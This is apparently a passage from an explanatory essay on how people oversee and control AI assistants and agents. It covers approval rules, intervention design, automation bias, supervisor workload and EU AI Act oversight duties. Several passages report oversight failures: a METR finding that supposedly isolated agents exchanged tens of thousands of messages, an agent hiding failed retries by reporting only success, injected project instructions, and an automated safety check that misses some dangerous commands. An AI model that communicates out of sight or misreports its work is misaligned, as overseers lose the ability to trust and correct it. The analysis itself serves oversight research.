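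More generally, let *G* be the gain from a wanted act, *L* the loss from an unwanted one and *c* the burden of a question. If asking is ever worthwhile, the assistant should wait when *pG* is less than *c*, and act when (1 − *p*)*L* is less than *c*. The second condition doesn't include *G* because the user receives the gain whether the assistant sends the message at once or asks first. The value of the message therefore doesn't justify sending it without asking.

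| Situation | *G* | *L* | *c* | Wait below | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 10 | 30 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.97 |
| The message contains confidential figures | 10 | 300 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.997 |
| She can easily withdraw the message | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| She is in a meeting | 10 | 30 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| She is giving a speech | 10 | 30 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The third row shows much of the value of undo. When mistakes are easy to reverse, the assistant can do more without asking. In the last row, a question burdens the user so much that the assistant should never ask.

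The rule can lead to the wrong choice if its numbers are wrong. Suppose the assistant estimates a probability *p* of 0.98 that the user wants each message in a batch sent, but she wants only 90 per cent of them sent. It sends them all, for an average value of 6, when asking would have given 8. The calculation also assumes that she answers each question correctly and that the fiftieth burdens her no more than the first, though by then she may have stopped reading them. The rule by itself gives her no control, since it only determines when the assistant hands a decision back. She gains some control if she can change the values, for instance by telling the assistant to assign a large negative value to any unwanted message to a client.

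### High automation with high control

Under Horvitz's rule, either the assistant or the user makes the decision for each message. In 1978, the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank had drawn up a ten-level scale for dividing decisions between people and computers. It runs from a computer that offers no help to one that "decides everything and acts autonomously, ignoring the human". Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objected that on a single scale, any increase in automation looks like a loss of control. He replaced the scale with two dimensions.

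| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | Riding a bicycle, playing the piano | A phone camera, a lift |
| Low human control | A clock, a mousetrap, a land mine | An airbag, a pacemaker |

A phone camera automatically adjusts its focus and aperture and compensates for a shaking hand. The user sees the picture before she takes it, and if the camera has focused on a bush instead of the person behind it, she can touch the person's face on the screen to correct it. Shneiderman wanted most complex tasks to combine high automation with high human control in this way. He made exceptions for tasks like opening an airbag, which has to happen before anyone could approve it, and playing the piano, because a pianist wants to play the music herself.

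Shneiderman's most detailed example is pain relief after surgery. A simple drip delivers a fixed dose. A more automated pump chooses the dose from sensors, which can't measure how much pain the patient feels. A third design lets the patient squeeze a trigger for a dose, but won't deliver another for six to ten minutes and limits the total over several hours. The version Shneiderman preferred keeps the trigger, uses sensors and machine learning to set a suitable dose, and explains the limits to her. This design gives her a lot of control, but she can't change the limit that prevents an overdose.

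Shneiderman regarded both excessive human control and excessive automation as dangers. His example of excessive automation is MCAS, the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, which was involved in two fatal crashes. Boeing's designers believed that the system couldn't fail, so they left it out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it.

Human control and automation can easily vary independently when they concern different decisions. A lift passenger chooses the floor, and the machinery handles the motor, brakes and doors. But when the decision is whether to send an email now, giving the assistant more say leaves the user with less, and the older one-dimensional scale describes this quite well. It is also unclear what counts as "high" control. Shneiderman rated lifts as high in human control although passengers do little more than press a button for a floor, and he acknowledged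 that researchers still needed objective measures of both dimensions.

Other critics think Shneiderman underestimated how independent AI would become. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) argues that people will soon live with many automated processes at once and won't have time to control each of them in detail. Shneiderman also denied that AI can be a teammate. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (Xu, 2026) accepts that an AI system might be both a tool and a collaborator, provided that people keep the leading role and the final authority. Under that condition, the woman needs much the same buttons whether or not the AI counts as a teammate.

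### Corrections that expire

In 2019 Saleema Amershi and colleagues at Microsoft published 18 guidelines for interaction between people and AI, which 49 design practitioners tested against 20 products. The guidelines cover first use, normal use, what happens when the system is wrong, and change over time. Under those that concern control, a user should be able to call on, dismiss and correct the system with little effort. The system should do less when her goal is unclear, show her how her actions will affect its future behaviour, and give her general settings for what it monitors and does. The guideline on correction is to make it easy to edit, refine or recover when the system is wrong, which is good advice for a draft but doesn't cover how to recover a message that has already been sent.

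A correction can be temporary or permanent. Herrmann reserved the word "intervention" for a temporary change, after which the automation resumes by itself, and called a permanent change a "reconfiguration". His example concerned emergency braking in lorries. Cars that join a motorway just ahead of a lorry can trigger the braking unnecessarily, so some drivers switch it off near junctions and forget to switch it on again. A button that suspended it for a set time would avoid this. If a driver presses the button at every junction, somebody should probably reconfigure the system.

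Herrmann sorted interventions into six levels by how much planning they require. The easiest is to pause the system, and the next is to take over or alter a single decision. The next three are to change a rule for the present case, to change one to see what happens, and to change one for certain future cases. At the highest level, a change affects several connected processes, and the user has to foresee the side effects. Herrmann also listed seven requirements for an interface that supports these interventions.

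| Requirement | What it could mean for the email assistant |
|---|---|
| Information for deciding whether and how to intervene, with nothing to memorise | She sees the 14 unsent messages and whom a pause would affect |
| A clear beginning and end, and clarity about who is in control | A notice reads "Paused until 15:00" |
| Controls that are easy to reach and use | The pause button is on her phone as well as her laptop |
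| A quick way to end the intervention and undo its effects | She can resume early and restore the original text |
| A record of interventions and their effects | She can look up which messages she held and why |
| A choice between kinds of intervention | She can hold one message, rewrite it or change a rule for the day |
| Separate access to sensing, deciding and acting | She can correct a wrong address without changing the rule about whom to tell |

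He derived the list from earlier design rules and from reasoning about examples. By his own account, no complete interface of this kind exists yet, and laboratory studies are difficult because people intervene in rare situations that nobody can stage reliably. He added that employees will seldom reject an AI's decision unless their organisation backs them.

After a pause, a system should either turn back on automatically or stay off, depending on which does less harm if nobody is paying attention. A lorry is more dangerous without emergency braking, so the braking system should turn back on even if the driver forgets to do it. But if a user pauses her email assistant for an hour because it is writing nonsense, and then gets held up in a meeting, an automatic restart will let it write nonsense again before she returns.

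### What people do with the controls

Commercial agents already offer some of these controls. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) describes a "Take Over" button in both Manus and OpenAI's Operator, which lets the user control the agent's computer directly. When she hands control back, Operator prompts her to record what she changed, because her intervention has left the agent with outdated information about the task.

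Microsoft's research prototype *Magentic-UI* (2025) lets people edit an agent's plan before it starts, take over its browser and approve certain actions. Twelve people who knew something about agents used it to order a pizza, collect recipes and compare aquarium prices, all at the same time. They gave it 74.58 out of 100 on a standard usability scale, but only 41.7 per cent said they would like to use it frequently. They often edited plans to add personal preferences, but the changes they made during a task had mixed success. One participant complained that the agent seemed to have "a set idea of what it wanted to do".

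Participants wanted to approve payments and outgoing emails, but half thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping basket. This fits Horvitz's rule, since an unwanted item is easy to remove from a basket. Four participants asked to go back to a completed step, change it and continue from there. That would be easy with a search, but a pizza order can't be changed once the pizza is in the oven.

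A second test replaced the person with a language model that could see a human-written plan for each task. The agent's completion rate on 162 tasks rose from 30.3 to 51.9 per cent with this simulated user, although the agent asked it for help in only 10 per cent of tasks. The simulated user also supplied the final answer in 18 per cent of tasks, so some of the gain may have come from its better-informed answers rather than from steering the agent.

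People seem to correct agents mostly by being more specific. In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), participants could rewrite the messages that a team of AI agents sent each other. They did so 24 times in eight sessions, usually to add detail and less often to simplify an instruction or change the goal.

*Plover* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) aims to make a user's corrections to an agent more precise. A new instruction often makes an agent rewrite its whole plan and lose finished work. Plover keeps the completed steps and revises only the rest, and the user can mark the right button on a screenshot instead of describing it. Of 38 difficult computer tasks, 26 failed or only partly succeeded when the agent worked alone. With a person's help, 23 of the 26 improved, 17 of them to complete success, after an average of 2.04 interventions each. The three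 that still failed include tasks in which an early planning mistake had spread to later steps.

That person was the first author, and Venkatesan and colleagues presented the result as an upper bound rather than typical performance. They also didn't rerun the tasks without help for comparison. They had chosen the 26 tasks because each had gone badly once, so a few might have gone better the next time anyway.

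TaskVM has the best evidence on undoing. In automated tests it restored the earlier state in 4 of 6 trials, while two ordinary agents, which had no undo command, failed in all 8 of theirs. TaskVM's user lists what she wants to change, such as the date of a briefing, and what must stay the same, such as a flight she has already booked. After the agent acts, a second instance of the same language model, which doesn't see the agent's reasoning, checks the screen against both lists. This check can detect an unwanted email but can't prevent one. TaskVM met every condition in 21 of 36 tasks, compared with 18 and 17 for the other two agents, but took about 2.2 times as long as the agent that scored 18.

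Yang and colleagues then had 37 people use both TaskVM and a chat window to supervise recordings of an agent at work. Eleven people made 17 rollbacks with TaskVM, and two people made four with the chat window. Most of the TaskVM rollbacks occurred in tasks that didn't call for one, which suggests that people will use an undo command if they can see it. Participants rated their control over recovery on a seven-point scale at 5.56 with TaskVM and 4.63 with chat, but their interventions succeeded equally often, in 18 of 35 scored attempts with each interface.

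The extra control may have been real despite this tie, which Yang and colleagues treated as a check that neither interface had offered easier opportunities to intervene. Oddly, 36 of the 37 participants succeeded with exactly one of the two interfaces, and nobody succeeded with both. This pattern is very unlikely to arise by chance, so something in the design probably determined who succeeded, perhaps which tasks each person received with which interface. The study establishes that people felt more in control, but not whether they actually had more control.

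### Real and apparent control

People can feel in control of a system even when its settings don't work. In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues gave people a social media feed with settings that either worked or had random effects. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed didn't match their expectations, they often blamed themselves.

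A feed can easily create this illusion because nobody knows what they would have seen with a different setting. A slider that tells the woman's assistant to "focus on important emails" could fool her in the same way. A stop button is much less likely to fool her, since she can see whether the messages stop.

Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022) tested whether YouTube's user controls prevent unwanted recommendations. Nearly 23,000 volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded what YouTube recommended after they rejected a video. For a control group, the extension did not pass the rejection on to YouTube, which gave Mozilla a comparison that ordinary users lack. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 per cent of unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history 29 per cent, "dislike" 12 per cent and "not interested" 11 per cent.

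These buttons had some effect, but most of the unwanted videos still came. YouTube replied that its controls deliberately don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints. Mozilla had counted similar videos as unwanted, whereas YouTube may have understood "not interested" to mean only this one video. The definition of controllability depends on the effect the user intended, and the button's label didn't tell her whether it would apply to similar videos or only to that one. The figures describe YouTube in 2022 and may not hold for it now.

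Even a little control over a system can make people more willing to use it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2018) asked people to predict students' test results and let them choose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. In one experiment, fewer than half chose the algorithm when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, but roughly 70 per cent chose it when they could adjust each forecast by up to 2, 5 or 10 percentile points. The size of the limit made little difference.

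People who could adjust the algorithm also made better forecasts, mainly because more of them used it. Their adjustments changed the forecasts, but too little to correct a bad one. They benefited because the algorithm forecast better than they did. A company could offer the same limited control to get users to accept an algorithm that forecasts worse than they do, and those users might be just as satisfied.

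Mozilla's method suggests telling the difference by comparing what a system does with and without the user's command. The woman could try this on a small scale with her rule about the client, by giving the assistant a harmless task that involves writing to him, such as confirming his office address, and seeing whether it asks her first.

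## Why being able to see and intervene is not always enough

Suppose the test goes well. The assistant asks before writing to the client, its log is complete and its stop button works, so its user can see and change what it does. Her office then puts her in charge of ten such assistants, which work for her colleagues. She can look at any action and stop any assistant, but she doesn't have time to look at every action, and she may not recognise a harmful one when she sees it.

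### From operator to supervisor

Thomas Sheridan called this kind of work supervisory control. He and William Ferrell developed the idea in the 1960s for robot arms on the Moon that people would operate from Earth. A radio signal takes more than two and a half seconds to get there and back, so an operator who steers the arm directly must make a small movement and wait to see the result before making the next. Ferrell and Sheridan proposed giving the arm its own computer, which would sense the arm's position and correct it at once, while the operator sent goals and read reports.

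Sheridan gave the supervisor five tasks: planning the work, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when something goes wrong and learning from the result. The computer makes fast corrections without the supervisor, so delay no longer limits them. But the supervisor no longer does the work herself, so she depends on monitoring to know how it is going.

Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) explains why people struggle to supervise automated industrial plants. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks that nobody could automate. They also ask operators to watch the automation, although vigilance research had found that even a motivated person can't watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. When the automation fails, the operator has to take over in unusual conditions that demand more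 skill than normal, but she is out of practice because the machine has been doing the work. Bainbridge concluded that plants where operators have to step in least often may have to spend the most on training them.

She also observed that automatic control can hide a fault until it is too late to correct. This happens because feedback, in Wiener's formula, makes the output hardly depend on the motor's strength, which is also what makes feedback useful. With λ at 1, a motor of strength 99 delivers 99 per cent of the commanded output, and after losing half its strength it still delivers 98 per cent. An operator watching the output will notice almost nothing, although the system has lost much of its capacity to cope with the next problem. An AI agent that retries every failed step until something works can similarly mislead its supervisor if it reports only that it succeeded.

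### Situation awareness and automation bias

The engineer Mica Endsley defined situation awareness in 1995 as perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. To supervise the ten assistants, the woman might have to notice that one of them has cancelled a room, realise that 30 people were due to meet there, and foresee that they will arrive at noon with nowhere to go. The log directly helps her only with noticing the cancellation.

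Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how automation affects situation awareness by giving people an expert system to help with navigation decisions and then making it fail. People with low awareness took longer to decide after the failure. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of low awareness was a shift from active to passive processing. Choosing a route requires working out how the roads, traffic and deadline fit together, but someone reading a recommended route can skip this, even with the same information on the screen.

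Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking. It can lead a person to miss a problem because the system raised no alarm (an error of omission), or to follow a wrong recommendation, sometimes despite contrary evidence (an error of commission). Checking takes effort, and most checks seem wasted when the system is usually right. If 1 per cent of actions are harmful and a check catches 80 per cent of those, she will make 125 checks, on average, for each harmful action she catches. Skipping some checks is reasonable when little is at stake. She shows automation bias when she checks less than the likely harm warrants, or trusts the system over better evidence of her own.

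*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience, even though they could see the mammogram and were free to reject the suggestion.

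### Ten agents and one supervisor

Even a supervisor who never tires or defers to the machine has limited time. Suppose she oversees ten assistants that each take 60 actions an hour, and each check takes her 30 seconds. She can check at most 120 of the 600 actions, or 20 per cent. If 1 per cent of the actions are harmful, there are six harmful actions an hour, and a random selection of 120 actions will include 1.2 of them on average. If she catches 80 per cent of those, she stops about one harmful action an hour, and about five get through.

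*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, makes its effectiveness depend on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them and whether the available interventions work. If we also ask whether she looks at all, the chance of stopping a harmful action is

P(looks) × P(recognises it, if she looks) × P(acts in time, if she recognises it).

In the example, this is 0.2 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.16. A display that let her recognise every harmful action she checked would raise it only to 0.2. More buttons would not raise it, much as extra responses did not help Ashby's regulator when it couldn't tell disturbances apart.

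Her office could change which actions she checks or how she checks them. The table gives the results per hour, using invented but plausible numbers.

| Arrangement | Harmful actions stopped | Harmful actions that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Random checks | 0.96 | 5.04 |
| Batches of ten, with 40% of harmful actions caught | 2.40 | 3.60 |
| A filter that selects 120 actions, including 90% of the harmful ones | 4.32 | 1.68 |
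| All irreversible actions first, then random checks | 0.96 | 5.04, of which 0.06 irreversible |

If she can look over ten related actions in a minute, such as ten invitations to the same meeting, batching lets her see all 600. She misses more because she has only six seconds for each, but batching is still worthwhile as long as she catches more than 16 per cent of the harmful actions.

The filter does much better because it lets her spend her time on the actions that are more likely to be harmful. It may also help her stay alert, since she now sees a harmful action about every 11 minutes instead of every 50. But she relies on it completely for the other 480 actions. If it selects only half of the harmful actions, 3.6 an hour get through.

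In the last row, 5 per cent of all actions are irreversible. Checking all 30 takes her 15 minutes, and she spends the rest of the hour on random checks. The number of harmful actions that pass doesn't change, but a harmful irreversible action now passes about every 17 hours instead of every four. The reversible ones that pass still do damage if nobody notices them in time to undo them.

All four arrangements depend on her log showing everything the agents do. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Checking them at 30 seconds each would take one person about 580 hours.

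### What people approve

Programmers already supervise agents in large numbers, and Anthropic has published figures on how users of its coding agent, Claude Code, do so. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent run without approving individual actions in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

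Anthropic interpreted this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, since 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. But experienced users may also take on harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledged, and an interruption rate doesn't show how many mistakes went unnoticed. The same study examined nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models and classified only 0.8 per cent as irreversible. At that rate, the woman could check every irreversible action in under three minutes an hour. But a language model made this classification, and about half of the actions were in software engineering, where mistakes are unusually easy to test for and reverse.

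In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an automated check would replace most requests for approval in Claude Code by default. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of permission requests but rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans. Anthropic took the high approval rate as a sign that many users were clicking without reading. The rate alone is weak evidence of this, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent of requests if 1 per cent were dangerous.

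An experiment in the same announcement provides better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that the check had allowed, so requiring both approvals would have blocked 943 commands, barely more than the check alone.

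The testers could read the command and had a button to refuse it. If the woman caught harmful actions at the same rate as the testers, her 120 random checks would stop one about every six hours. But the testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and people may read more carefully when a command could delete their own files. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in showing that its product was safer than manual review.

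Its figures from real use are less convincing. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent with the automated check. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and a model graded the harm.

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, accepted that constant requests wear people out and that the automated check was an improvement, but noted that it still missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. He also asked for independent confirmation of the company's wider claims about security. He worried about attacks in which an agent follows a project's ordinary-looking instructions and runs a malicious program before the project's tests. The command may look harmless to a person or a classifier, so Willison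 preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers and found that much of their supervision happened before the agent acted, when they set its limits and planned the work with it. The developers also watched the agent and reviewed its results. Reading all the code was hard, so some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, although code can pass its tests and still not work. The researchers described the developers' aim as efficient rather than perfect oversight. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. All 17 used agents regularly, so less experienced people may well find oversight harder.

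### Whether the final say improves the result

Coding agents are a recent example of a much older arrangement, in which a machine gives advice and a person decides. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people and AI performed alone and together. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

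Hedges' *g* is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which describes how widely individual scores vary. By this measure, combinations of people and AI did better than people working alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two partners by 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

The result depended heavily on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46, and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrated this with two tasks from an earlier study, both using an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time.

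| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggested that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who can barely recognise a fake review can't tell which of the AI's answers to overrule. The combinations also did worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better, when the task was to choose between fixed options. They did slightly better when it was to create something, but this gain could have been chance. On average, neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference, which agrees with the mixed results of the explanation experiments on apartment prices and exam answers.

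These results are evidence against the idea that information and a veto are enough, but they have limits. The AI systems were older than today's agents. The comparison with the better partner is also demanding, because an employer often doesn't know beforehand which partner is better. And in most such experiments, the researchers already know the right answer. But when an assistant asks whether to disappoint the client or the woman's manager, the right answer depends on her priorities, and an AI with better general judgement may still get it wrong.

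*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the same studies and argued that most had given people no chance to learn. A typical experiment was one session of about 30 trials, without practice or feedback on which answers were correct. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave such feedback.

In studies without feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.17. With feedback they did better by 0.12, though either difference could plausibly be zero. The contrast was larger when people also saw explanations, with the combination doing worse by 0.31 without feedback and better by 0.30 with it. This makes sense, because someone who learns which answers were wrong can also learn to recognize bad explanations.

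But the second of those figures rests on only 24 of the 370 results, and its credible interval includes zero. No study had varied feedback experimentally, so the studies that provided it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues acknowledged this and called for experiments. Their reanalysis weakens the general conclusion that people make good AI worse, but it doesn't yet establish that feedback solves the problem. Many users also receive little feedback outside the laboratory. For example, a client offended by a cancelled call may simply take his business elsewhere.

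### Prevention, detection, gates and switches

"Human oversight" can mean approving an email before it goes out or reading about it a week later. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight. Control covers technical and operational measures, before or during use, that prevent failures. Oversight covers policy and governance, as well as reviews after the event that detect failures, correct them or give people reasons to avoid them in future. The woman's stop button is control, and her weekly reading of the log is oversight.

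Control requires either limits defined in advance or a person who can judge quickly enough. A mail server can block messages to people outside the company, but a person has to judge whether a message is tactless. Oversight requires someone who understands the system well enough to detect a failure. To prevent the next one, that person also needs some means of control. Manheim and Homewood warned that adding a person to approve a decision the system has effectively already made gives only "a veneer of human oversight".

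Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, made a different distinction, based on what happens if the person does nothing. Her involvement is constitutive if the system can't produce its output without her, as when an email waits for her approval. It is corrective if the system proceeds by default and she can prevent or change the output, as when an email goes out after 30 seconds unless she cancels it. They compared the constitutive role to a gate and the corrective role to a switch. Approval and veto may be neighbouring steps on a scale of automation levels, but if she is away from her desk, the email that needs her approval stays unsent, while the one she could have cancelled goes out.

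With a gate, every action by the ten assistants would wait for her approval. She can make only 120 checks an hour, so each assistant would slow from 60 actions an hour to 12. At her 80 per cent catch rate, only 0.24 harmful actions would pass each hour, but her colleagues would lose four-fifths of the work. With a switch, they would keep all the work, but about five harmful actions would pass each hour. The gate also works better only if she reads what she approves. If she caught harmful actions at the same rate as the paid testers, 86 per cent of those that reached the gate would pass.

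Users can correct a system at different times. The woman can watch and cancel a message before it goes out, or review yesterday's messages and change the settings for tomorrow. She can also set rules in advance and revise them as she sees how they work. Baum and Laux suggested that such rules may remain workable when agents act too fast for anyone to correct individual actions. This is plausible, but the rules still have to anticipate the harmful cases.

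### What the law asks of an overseer

Governments began requiring human oversight before there was much evidence that it worked. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021, revised 2022) surveyed 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by machine, some stressed that officials could overrule the algorithm, and others required "meaningful" human involvement. Green argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies require, and that the policies make matters worse by reassuring the public about faulty algorithms and letting agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm.

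Green proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification democratically before the agency could adopt the algorithm. Placing the burden of proof on the agency is sensible, but this process suits a welfare office better than a person choosing a calendar assistant.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets out oversight requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly and remain aware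 of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop the system safely. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for certain public authorities.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as employment and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A calendar assistant would normally fall outside Article 14.

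Baum and Laux read Article 14 as requiring that a person in a position to correct the system also be prepared and able to intervene effectively. That reading answers part of Green's criticism. But awareness of automation bias is a modest safeguard against it, and a provider could supply every feature Article 14 lists without measuring how many errors overseers catch.

An overseer also needs the authority to intervene. The Act separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give their overseers training, authority and support. The EDPS recalled that in 2020 an algorithm from England's exams regulator gave about 40 per cent of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

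### How far better design helps

Many researchers reply that these are failures of particular designs and that better designs would let people supervise well. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which drew on workshops with prospective users, accepts that automation can cause over-reliance, reduced situation awareness and loss of skill, but looks for interfaces that support effective oversight without reducing the automation. *What it takes to control AI by design* (2026) proposes that people keep learning alongside the machine, with one mode for stable conditions and another for adapting to change. It reports high and consistent performance when people and a machine classified texts this way, but one demonstration can't show that the method would work for agents that book trips and send email.

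The evidence partly supports the reply. Berger and colleagues' results suggest that feedback helps people use explanations, and the workload example shows how much it matters which actions reach the supervisor. The higher rejection rate for plans may also mean people engage more with a decision about the whole task than with a stream of small requests. But people often reject a plan because they would prefer a different one, so this rate doesn't measure how well they catch harmful actions. Some popular suggestions have weaker support. For example, EDPS recommended showing people how confident the AI is, but confidence statements made no significant difference on average in the meta-analysis.

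The largest measured improvement, from 13.6 to 89 per cent of dangerous commands stopped, came from having another automated system do most of the checking. This is better design, and Anthropic still advised people to review high-stakes changes themselves. But the improvement came from relying less on people to see and intervene, so it doesn't show that being able to do so is enough to keep them safe.

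Her office could use that experiment's method to test how well she supervises. Each day it could add a few harmless imitations of harmful actions to her queue and count how many she stops. If it told her immediately about each one she missed, she would also get the feedback that most of the laboratory studies left out.

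## Whether a system can serve people who cannot see or control it

If the woman catches few of the planted errors, her office could train her, or it could decide that the ten assistants don't need her. Assistants that nobody watches might serve her colleagues just as well, but her poor results wouldn't show whether that is true. They would suggest that seeing and intervening are not enough, though both could still be necessary.

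### The argument for necessity

Mann's own case for observable and controllable technology leaned heavily on his definitions. A better argument has four premises:

1. A system serves a person only if it advances aims that she endorses.
2. Her aims change, and nobody can specify them fully in advance.
3. A system can follow these changes only through feedback from her.
4. She can give this feedback only if she can notice a mismatch between her aims and what the system does, and can act on it.

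If all four are true, a system that she can't observe and control will eventually stop serving her, though it may serve her until then. An assistant she set up on Monday may do exactly what she wants until Thursday, when she takes on a new client who hates having his calls moved.

The premise that nobody can specify her aims in advance has good support. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that nobody can write a reward function, the score a machine works to maximise, that leads to the right behaviour in every situation. It compares this problem to incomplete contracts in economics. A contract for a new kitchen probably doesn't say what the builder should do if he finds a Roman mosaic under the floor, and the owner may not know what she wants until he finds one.

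The premise about endorsement suits adults better than small children. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagined a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They thought it would be irresponsible for the car to show her a big red off switch, because she could hardly understand a problem with its driving. The car can serve her without giving her any control, but only if her parents or someone else can judge what is good for her.

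### A pacemaker, brakes, a lift and a surgeon

Adults also depend on machines and experts they can't watch or direct. These cases differ in who observes what is happening and when the person can say what she wants.

| Case | What the person observes | Who or what else observes | When she exercises control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker | Symptoms such as dizziness | The device's sensors, and the clinic that reads its records | When she agrees to the implant, and at check-ups |
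| Anti-lock brakes | The road and the feel of the pedal | Sensors on the wheels | While she brakes and steers |
| Lift | The floor number and the doors | Inspectors and maintenance engineers | When she chooses a floor |
| Surgery under general anaesthetic | Nothing | The surgeon and the anaesthetist | When she consents beforehand |

A pacemaker sends a small electrical pulse to the heart if the next beat doesn't come in time. Many models also have a motion sensor and raise the heart rate when the wearer climbs stairs. Feedback from the wearer's body is enough for the device to meet needs that change from minute to minute, without her noticing or doing anything. But the sensor can't detect a change in what she wants from the treatment. If she is dying and wants the device turned off, she has to tell her doctors.

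Anti-lock brakes challenge the premise that aims change. When a wheel is about to lock, valves release and restore the brake pressure many times a second, which no driver could do by foot or would want to approve each time. The driver's aim is to keep the wheels turning so that she can steer, and engineers could specify it in advance because it hardly ever changes. Their specification is still imperfect, because on loose gravel a locked wheel can dig in and stop the car sooner. Most cars have no button to turn the system off. Drivers generally gain more on wet roads than they lose on gravel, but someone who lives at the end of a long gravel track might want such a button.

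Passengers in a lift control the aim that varies, which is the floor they want. They can't inspect the cable or adjust the motor, but they don't need to if somebody competent does. The lift therefore refutes only an extreme version of the argument, in which a person must see and steer every part of a machine.

Surgery is harder to reconcile with the argument. A patient who consents to an operation exercises control beforehand, even though she can't observe or change anything while it happens. But suppose a patient arrives unconscious after a road accident and the surgeons operate without asking her. If she recovers and is grateful, they have advanced an aim she endorses, although she had no control at any stage. Seeing and controlling are therefore not strictly necessary for a person to be served.

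The surgeons succeeded because nearly everyone in her position wants to live. They would be more likely to fail a patient who refuses blood transfusions for religious reasons, which is why many Jehovah's Witnesses carry a card stating their refusal. The card lets them control in advance a decision that a surgeon would otherwise probably get wrong.

A system can serve a person who neither sees nor controls it as long as her aims are stable or easy to guess, much as an engineer can leave a quantity unobserved if it settles by itself. When her aims are unusual or likely to change, the system will serve her reliably only if somebody can detect when its actions don't match her aims and she has some way to make those aims known. This claim is weaker than Mann's, because someone else can do the observing and she can exercise control before or after the event. It still covers the calendar example,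 because the assistant can't work out from what most people want whether its user would rather disappoint her manager or her client.

### Tools that disappear in use

A person who needs to be able to see what a system is doing may not want to see it all the time. In *Being and Time* (1927), the philosopher Martin Heidegger observed that a skilled carpenter focuses on the job and notices her hammer only when something goes wrong, for example if the hammer breaks.

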